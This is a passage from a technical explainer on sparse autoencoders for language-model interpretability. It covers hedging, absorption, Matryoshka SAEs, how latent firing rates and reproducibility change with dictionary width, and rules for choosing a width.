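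The simplest case has one latent for a parent and a child feature that only occurs with it. Suppose the latent's direction is at an angle $\theta$ from the parent's direction, towards the child's. The squared error is lowest when the latent captures as much of the activations as possible, so the best angle maximises

$$p_{10}\cos^2\theta + p_{11}(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2$$

which gives

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2p_{11}}{p_{10}}$$

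The angle is zero only if the child never occurs. In one of Chanin and colleagues' tests on artificial data, the parent was present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, so $p_{11}$ was 0.05 and $p_{10}$ was 0.20. The formula gives an angle of about 13°, with the child's component 0.24 times as large as the parent's. They found that it was about a quarter as large in the trained SAE. Raising the L1 penalty did not help.

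Hedging does not change the latent's firing rate in this case, because the child never occurs without the parent. It can change the rate when two features are correlated but also occur separately. In another test, one feature occurred on 25% of inputs and the other occurred alone on 7.5%, so a latent that mixes the two could fire on up to 32.5%. In that test, a strong enough L1 penalty did prevent hedging, because the extra firings add to the penalty.

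Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in SAEs trained on language models. A latent hedges when it mixes in parts of other features. They trained an SAE, added 64 latents, and continued training. They also continued training a copy without the added latents. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose the mixed-in parts when those features get their own latents. So the researchers measured how much the old latents' decoder directions had changed along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the same measurement for random directions.

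The tests covered widths from 128 to 65,536, mainly on Gemma 2 2B. Hedging was far worse at 4,096 latents and below. It fell as the SAEs got wider but was still present at 65,536. In one example, a single latent added to an SAE with 8,192 learned to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use mainly to link to style sheets.

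Firing rates may fall with width partly because wider dictionaries remove mistaken activations. A latent in a narrow dictionary may fire on some tokens only because it mixes in a correlated feature, and it stops firing on them when that feature gets its own latent. This lowers the original latent's firing rate without making its meaning more specific.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are designed to keep general latents intact as the dictionary grows. In the version described by Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, one dictionary contains several smaller ones. The smallest consists of the first $m_1$ latents, the next of the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full width. Each has to reconstruct the activations on its own:

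$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents.

In an SAE with 300 latents, trained on the activations of a small model of children's stories, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. Matryoshka SAEs address this problem, called absorption. If a smaller dictionary in a Matryoshka SAE includes the general latent but not the "Lily" latent, it would reconstruct "Lily" less well if the general latent did not fire on that word, so absorption would increase the loss.

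On Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than other SAEs, and their decoder directions were less similar to each other, a sign of less composition. Their reconstruction error was slightly higher. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka SAEs also had less splitting in a standard benchmark, and that their performance on practical tasks improved or held steady as the width grew, but it concludes that nesting does not fully solve these problems.

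Hedging remains a problem in Matryoshka SAEs because the smaller dictionaries inside them are narrow. Chanin and colleagues point out that hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some. They therefore gave the loss of each smaller dictionary an adjustable weight, so that the two errors could partly cancel.

In a test on artificial data with one parent feature and three child features, a weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect latents. For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers trained SAEs with 32,768 latents that contained smaller dictionaries of 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192. Multiplying the weight by about 0.75 at each step inwards gave better results on several tests than either equal weights or no nesting. One test favoured larger weights, and the researchers do not fully understand why. They do not expect a single weight per level to remove both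 errors for every feature.

Nesting should make firing rates more unequal at a given L0. In the fruit example, it would keep the general latent at 1,000 firings per million tokens instead of 600. With $k$ fixed, the other latents together would have to fire 400 fewer times per million tokens. The average firing rate would stay the same, but the common latents would fire more often and the typical latent less often. This may partly explain why nested dictionaries had especially many dead latents in *SynthSAEBench*.

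### Rarer concepts or finer cuts

The stitching results can be used to estimate how much of the fall in the average firing rate comes from each source, at least for the two narrowest GPT-2 SAEs. Adding the 657 novel latents from the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent SAE gives an intermediate dictionary that captures the new information but still uses the old latents for the old information.

| Dictionary | Latents | L0 | Average firing rate |
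|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower SAE | 768 | 35.2 | 4.6% |
| Narrower SAE plus novel latents | 1,425 | 53.1 | 3.7% |
| Wider SAE | 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.6% |

On a logarithmic scale, adding the novel latents accounts for 36% of the fall in the average firing rate, and replacing the old latents with their finer counterparts accounts for 64%. (The post also gives the wider SAE's L0 as 35.0 in one place, which would raise the 64% to 70%.) The split depends on the order of the steps. If the replacement came first, it would account for the entire fall, because the remaining 879 latents fire on only about 2.5% of tokens on average. The novel latents fire slightly more often, on about 2.7% of tokens, so adding them would raise the average a little.

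The 768 old latents fired 35 times per token in total, while their 879 finer counterparts fire about 22 times. Splitting alone would have left the total unchanged, but composition, absorption and the disappearance of hedging all lower it. Some old latents may also have had no counterpart, and novel latents may have taken over some of their firings.

The information that a wider SAE adds can be common. A latent that fires on 2.7% of tokens represents something common that the narrower SAE left out because it had only 768 latents. When dictionaries this small get wider, the median firing rate falls mainly because latents for common things become more specific and the next most useful features are a little less common than the earlier ones.

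The balance between new information and finer divisions of existing concepts could be different with millions of latents, where rare concepts do get their own latents as the width grows. But named concepts can explain only a small part of the shift, since by the earlier estimate single words account for at most 6% of the live latents in Claude 3 Sonnet's widest dictionary. The rest probably include other rare things and finer divisions like the eleven San Francisco latents. Leask and colleagues did not stitch dictionaries of that size, so the balance there is unknown.

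## Does the distribution settle at some width?

Nobody has found a width at which the distribution settles, although the answer depends on whether "settle" refers to the firing rates, the shape of the distribution, or the individual latents. At a fixed L0, firing rates keep falling as long as some of the added latents stay alive. The distribution may keep roughly the same shape as it moves to lower rates, but the measurements cover few widths. Only some latents recur across widths and training runs, and the group that recurs keeps growing as dictionaries widen.

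### Firing rates keep falling

On average, a live latent fires on a fraction $L_0/N$ of tokens, where $N$ is the number of live latents. This average can level off only if $N$ stops growing or $L_0$ grows as fast as $N$. In the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, $N$ grew roughly as the width to the power 0.7, so at constant $L_0$ each doubling of the width would lower the average by about 38%. Raising $L_0$ in proportion to the width works only up to a point, because reconstruction becomes trivial once $L_0$ approaches the number of activation dimensions.

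The amount of training text sets a floor on the average firing rate of live latents. Over $T$ training tokens, the latents fire $L_0 T$ times in total. If a latent needs $m$ firings to learn a useful direction, at most $L_0 T/m$ latents can be alive, and their average rate cannot fall below $m/T$. If $m$ is 4,000, which is only a guess, and $L_0$ is 32, the 40 billion tokens that Gao and colleagues used for their widest dictionary could support at most 320 million live latents, each firing on average once in 10 million tokens. More text would lower this floor, so it reflects the training budget and not the language model.

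### Does the shape stay the same?

If the shape has settled, histograms of the live latents' firing rates will coincide at every width once the rates are scaled by $N/L_0$.

The firing-rate histograms for different widths cannot coincide at the top, because the densest latents keep their firing rates as the dictionary grows. But few latents are this dense, so the rest of the histogram could still settle.

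The embedding SAEs of O'Neill and colleagues suggest that whether the distribution settles depends on $k$. Between 3,072 and 12,288 latents, its shape hardly changed at $k = 64$. At $k = 16$ it had not settled, and the standard deviation of the log10 firing rates rose from about 0.6 to 0.8. If the rates are log-normal, this would raise the share of firings that come from the most frequent 1% of latents from about 17% to 31%.

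For language models, the evidence for a constant shape is indirect. A log-normal curve with a fixed spread can reproduce the slopes of two Gemma Scope dictionaries, but one is only twice as wide as the other. In the stitching experiments on GPT-2, the share of novel latents was also about the same at every width up to 49,152, as expected if each widening added a similar mixture of latents.

Gemma Scope would allow a better test, since it has six widths from 16,384 to 524,288 for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The test could go as follows:

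1. Run all six SAEs on the same tokens, and record each one's L0 and every latent's firing count.
2. Remove dead latents using a window proportional to the width, such as 10 million tokens for the widest SAE and about 310,000 for the narrowest. A fixed window would cut off more of the rare end in the wider dictionaries.
3. Set aside latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, and scale the other rates by $N/L_0$.
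4. Compare the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles across widths.

A sample of 20 million tokens should be enough. With a spread of 0.53 decades and an L0 of 50, the 10th-percentile latent in the widest SAE would fire about 190 times, so its measured rate would have a sampling error of about 7%, or somewhat more because firings are clustered. The 90th-percentile rate would be about 23 times the 10th. If the spread instead grew by 0.05 decades with each doubling of width, that ratio would reach about 100 at the widest SAE, which would be easy to see.

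Judging smaller differences would also require several SAEs of the same width trained with different random seeds. Gemma Scope does not include them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose write that Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them every SAE in the suite used the same seed.

### Do the same latents come back?

Two SAEs can have nearly identical distributions of firing rates and still contain different latents. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine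 similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared by this definition.

Among nine SAEs, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. So a dictionary seems to contain some latents that training finds repeatedly and others that differ from run to run.

The overlap fell with wider dictionaries and larger $k$, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale".

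The latents that fired most often in one SAE over 10 million tokens tended to appear in all the others, and the rarest tended to appear in none of them. Between these extremes, firing rate did not reliably predict whether a latent was shared, and many unshared latents fired more often than latents that all nine SAEs had in common.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* estimates, for each latent, how often a similar one appears in other runs. It calls a latent stable if a match appears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if one appears in at most 5%. In its main setting, stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. The table shows the share of stable latents at three widths and the growth in their number, calculated from those shares.

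| Language model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents | Growth in the number of stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 34% | 36% | 39% | 4.6-fold |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 45% | 44% | 43% | 3.9-fold |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48% | 47% | 43% | 3.6-fold |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42% | 56% | 63% | 6.0-fold |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51% | 57% | 32% | 2.5-fold |
| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 46% | 53% | 46% | 4.0-fold |
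| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 65% | 65% | 59% | 3.6-fold |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 56% | 55% | 48% | 3.4-fold |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 68% | 63% | 51% | 3.0-fold |

The stable share was lower at the widest size than at the narrowest in seven of the nine settings, which fits Paulo and Belrose's finding. The number of stable latents still grew in all nine settings, by a factor of 2.5 to 6 for a fourfold increase in width, with no sign of leveling off by 65,536 latents.

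The share of unstable latents has no consistent trend with width, as it fell in four settings and rose in five. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, it rose from 10% to 47% at the last doubling. Low firing rates alone cannot explain which latents are unstable. With $k = 64$ and 65,536 latents, the average latent fires on about 0.1% of tokens, which is less often than the unstable latents in the main setting. Yet in most settings, the great majority of latents at that width were not unstable.

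The percentages in the two studies are hard to compare directly. Paulo and Belrose require both encoder and decoder to match, while the later study compares only decoder directions and lets several latents match the same one. The two studies also train their autoencoders on different parts of the language model.

The sparsity method also makes a large difference. On layer 7 of GPT-2 with 16,384 latents, 9.8% of latents were unstable in a TopK SAE with $k = 64$, but only 0.3% were in an L1 SAE with an L0 of 62. The L1 SAE explained less of the variance, 83% against 89%. This difference between methods helps explain why *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had earlier compared two random seeds and found training robust to the choice. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier reports of more than 90% of latents being shared came from narrower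 SAEs with ReLU activations.

Training for longer reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the 2026 study's main TopK setting, the unstable share fell at first as the training text increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, then levelled off at about 8%.

### Stable regions with unstable latents

Unstable latents contribute little individually. The researchers removed random groups of stable latents, then removed four times as many unstable ones to allow for their lower firing rates. Removing the unstable ones did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. A language model also wrote descriptions of the latents. Among latents with good descriptions, 39% of the unstable ones had descriptions that mentioned a "substring", such as words beginning with "Tro", compared with 11% of the stable ones.

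Even so, the decoder directions of unstable latents occupy fewer dimensions than those of stable latents. Their effective number of dimensions is about 59 to 65% of GPT-2's 768, against about 80% for equally large groups of stable latents. The main directions of the unstable latents in one run also describe those of another run well. Unstable latents therefore occupy much the same subspace in each run but divide it differently.

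An artificial example shows how this can happen. The researchers built 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, with 80 pointing in unrelated directions and 20 lying in a single plane. They trained several TopK SAEs on sums of eight features at a time. Every run recovered the 80 unrelated features almost perfectly. The latents for the 20 features in the plane matched across runs only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs recovered roughly the same plane.

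This suggests that the regions of activation space a dictionary's latents cover might settle, becoming consistent across runs even though the latents do not. But the artificial example only shows that crowding into few dimensions is enough to cause instability, and the study does not claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

The study also tried to build a more reproducible dictionary of the same width. It pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and trained them briefly. This dictionary reconstructed GPT-2's activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. Some latents moved towards less reproducible directions during this training, so the reconstruction loss seems to reward some of the instability.

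### What would happen with more latents than features?

Bricken and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that a large enough dictionary finds the model's true features. If so, once every feature has a latent, further latents have nothing new to represent. The distribution would then settle only if those surplus latents died, but using them in other ways often lowers the training loss.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses artificial data with 3,200 features, about 20 of which are active at a time. If the features are equally common, occur independently, always have strength 1 and point in roughly perpendicular directions, a dictionary with 3,200 latents can give each feature its own latent, which fires on about one input in 160. Three things can then happen to each extra latent in a wider dictionary.

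**It dies.** A dead latent costs nothing in the loss, although AuxK would keep pushing it to reduce the remaining error.

A latent added to a wider dictionary may duplicate another latent. An L1 penalty does not discourage the copy. Under TopK, a duplicate can take up one of the $k$ places, which discourages copies when places are scarce. In Neel Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, the very rare latents were partial copies that shared an encoder direction but not a decoder direction.

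**The surplus latent represents a combination.** Suppose it points along the sum of two features. When both are present, firing it in place of their two separate latents lowers the L1 penalty, as in the earlier example of two latents at right angles. Each feature occurs independently on one input in 160, so the surplus latent fires on about one in 25,600.

There are about 5.1 million such pairs, so the dictionary could grow 1,600-fold before it had a latent for each one, and it could then add latents for triples. With a latent for every pair, ten latents could represent the 20 active features, so L0 would halve and the average latent would fire about once in 510,000 inputs. Firing rates would therefore keep falling long after the dictionary had a latent for every feature.

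TopK weakens this incentive. With $k = 20$, a pair latent helps mainly on inputs with more than 20 active features, which are about 44% of inputs in this example. The incentive is weaker still if the two features vary independently in strength, because a single latent can only scale them up and down together, which makes the reconstruction less accurate.

In this example, a surplus would also add a second peak to the histogram, at a firing rate more than a hundred times lower than the first. Gao and colleagues saw only one peak in their dictionaries. Their dictionaries may have had no surplus, but real features vary so much in frequency that the two groups could also have merged into one peak.

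Recent benchmarks with known features leave this question open because they deliberately use dictionaries with fewer latents than there are features. *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time, and recommends training SAEs with 4,096 latents on the grounds that SAEs for language models are always narrower than the number of true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) follows that advice, training 35 SAEs of that width (five designs at seven levels of L0), and assumes they learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features.

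The same benchmark could test surplus width if someone trained SAEs on it with, say, 32,768 latents, twice the number of features. One of its scores matches latents to features one to one and averages the similarity over the matched pairs. Half the latents would be left out of that average, so a dictionary full of duplicates could get a perfect score. Another score, uniqueness, is the number of different features that are the best match for at least one latent, divided by the number of latents, so it could not exceed 50%. Telling duplicates from combinations would also require checking whether each surplus latent resembles one feature strongly or two features about equally.

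Even if the distribution of firing rates settles at some width, that width may be hard to find. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, most SAE designs missed nearly all the features even though they had a latent available for each one.

### Reasons to doubt that there is a right width

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* defines the canonical units that an endpoint would have to provide as unique (no other set would do as well), complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller parts). The stitching and meta-SAE results suggest that a dictionary becomes more complete but less atomic as it widens. Leask and colleagues conclude that training larger SAEs is unlikely to produce canonical units, though they are unsure whether such units exist.

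The evidence does not rule out a design that avoids the conflict. Matryoshka SAEs reduce part of it by keeping general latents alongside specific ones. The conclusion is strongest for standard SAEs, whose training rewards sparse combinations.

An infinitely wide dictionary with $k = 1$ reconstructs activations perfectly from meaningless directions, which is another reason not to rely on width. Gao and colleagues add that a TopK dictionary with their initialisation would be optimal in this limit before any training. Such a dictionary would be the same for any language model.

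No real dictionary is near that limit across the whole space. A single latent can reconstruct a vector to within 10% of its squared length only if it points within about 18° of that vector. If activations pointed equally in all directions of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, reconstructing them this way would take more than $10^{380}$ latents. For a feature that occupies few dimensions, such as a circle, a few latents are enough, and adding more only divides the feature more finely.

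For such features, it is doubtful that a correct number of latents exists. In the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah describes a feature manifold as something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features. Each direction in the manifold has a fixed meaning, but no direction is special. If every direction counted as a feature, no finite dictionary could be complete. Olah also raises the possibility that some manifolds have a natural set of axes, in which case a small fixed number of latents might be right for them.

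### What greater width may never reach

Some of a language model's features may be too rare for any practical dictionary to capture. In another essay in the same issue, Olah compares these features to dark matter. Anthropic's widest dictionary, which he puts at 13 million features, had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about street intersections and knew of small coffee shops. Olah estimates that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which would mean at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer. The total would be more than a billion, in line with the estimate from the concept threshold.

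The two estimates are not independent, since both start from the same dictionary and assume that specific knowledge is represented by specific features. The New York City example calls that assumption into question. Olah's other example, that a model may have features for particular passages it has memorised, avoids this objection. Such features could be both numerous and extremely rare.

Olah suggests that it may be effectively impossible to resolve features below some level of rarity, though he leaves open whether a much more efficient method could change this. The amount of training data alone sets such a limit. A feature that occurs once in 100 billion tokens would have less than an even chance of appearing in 40 billion tokens of training text, and a wider dictionary would not help. If most features are that rare, the lower end of a measured firing-rate distribution marks the limit of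 what training could find, and the model's own distribution extends far below it.

A different obstacle appears in the reconstruction error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs on about 247,000 activations. They fitted a linear map $B$ that predicts the error from the original activation, which splits the error into two parts:

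$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + r$$

The map predicts the linear part $Bx$, and $r$ is the nonlinear remainder. Depending on the SAE, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. The size of the error was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained for the great majority of SAEs.

As the dictionary widened at a fixed L0, the linear part of the SAE error shrank. The nonlinear part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers with the most SAEs, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. In a layer-20 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 60, the two parts were about equal. If the nonlinear part never shrinks, widening that SAE could remove at most about half of its remaining error. The evidence for a constant nonlinear part was weaker in the four other layers examined, where it fell somewhat with width, though few SAEs were available there.

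Engels and colleagues hypothesise that the linear part consists mostly of features the SAE has not yet learned and dense activity that no sparse dictionary would capture. The nonlinear part would then consist mostly of mistakes the SAE introduces when it approximates the features it has learned. To check this, they used an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations, in which they knew every component, and added noise to both the activations and the SAE's output. Their estimate of the dense activity had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and their estimate of the introduced mistakes had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise added to the output. The same method failed on sums of random vectors, so the interpretation depends on real features being arranged much like an SAE's latents.

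Other tests support treating the two parts separately. An SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part. The latents of the SAE trained on the nonlinear part were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable. Choosing the active latents with a slower, more accurate search reduced the total error by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Larger SAEs also mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

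Nonlinear error that does not shrink as the dictionary widens could also affect firing rates. As a dictionary learns more of the missing features, less learnable error remains, so a growing share of new latents may split existing features more finely or die. The nonlinear error gives no reason to expect firing rates to settle, and because of it, later shifts in the distribution may reveal less about the language model.

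### Rules for choosing where to stop

Without a natural endpoint, researchers need some other rule for when to stop widening, such as stopping when the reconstruction error levels off. In the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 SAEs, doubling the width at $k = 32$ lowers the error by 4.7% at 1 million latents and 3.6% at 16.8 million. The improvement shrinks but never reaches zero, so this rule needs an arbitrary cut-off.

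The statistical principle of minimum description length gives a cut-off by penalizing width. By this principle, the best model is the one that allows the shortest complete description of the data. For an SAE, that description includes which latents are active on each token, their strengths and a correction for the remaining error. Identifying an active latent with firing rate $f$ takes about $\log_2(1/f)$ bits, so halving every rate adds one bit per active latent. Doubling the width at $k = 32$ therefore adds about 32 bits per token.

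In return, the correction gets shorter. If the error is spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, doubling the width from $n$ saves about

$$\frac{d}{2}\log_2\frac{L(n)}{L(2n)}$$

bits per token, where $L$ is the reconstruction error. The table uses Gao and colleagues' formula to find the value of $d$ at which the saving just pays for the extra 32 bits. It ignores the cost of describing the dictionary itself.

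| Width before doubling | Fall in error from doubling | Dimensions needed for doubling to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 5.6% | about 770 |
| 1 million | 4.7% | about 920 |
| 16.8 million | 3.6% | about 1,200 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 2.2% | about 2,000 |

The rule's answer is very sensitive to $d$, the number of dimensions over which the error is spread. If the error were spread over 920 dimensions, widening would stop being worthwhile at about 1 million latents, whereas with 2,000 dimensions it would be worthwhile up to about a billion. In practice the error is not spread evenly, so the right value of $d$ can't be inferred from the size of the language model. The rule also measures how compactly a dictionary describes activations, which can favour combinations over the basic features a person might want, as the colour-and-shape example shows.

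Choosing the width with the most reproducible latents would give different widths for different layers. The stable share was highest at 16,384 latents in five of the nine settings above, at 32,768 in two and at 65,536 in two. Choosing by reproducibility would also favor L1 SAEs, despite their worse reconstructions.

Practical tests do not identify one width either. Gao and colleagues scored GPT-2 small SAEs on how well the reconstructions preserve the model's predictions, how well single latents predict the labels of 61 datasets, how simply text patterns explain the latents, and how few of the model's outputs change when a latent is removed. More latents generally improved all of these scores, except when L0 was close to the number of dimensions. Among the widths they tried, the widest dictionary would therefore usually score best.

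Leask and colleagues recommend trying SAEs of several widths on the task and choosing the one that works best. Someone looking for a rare named concept can start with the rough minimum number of live latents that the threshold rule gives for the concept's frequency. Someone who wants a general latent, such as one for every word beginning with S, may do better with a narrower dictionary, because it has fewer specific latents to absorb the general latent's firings.
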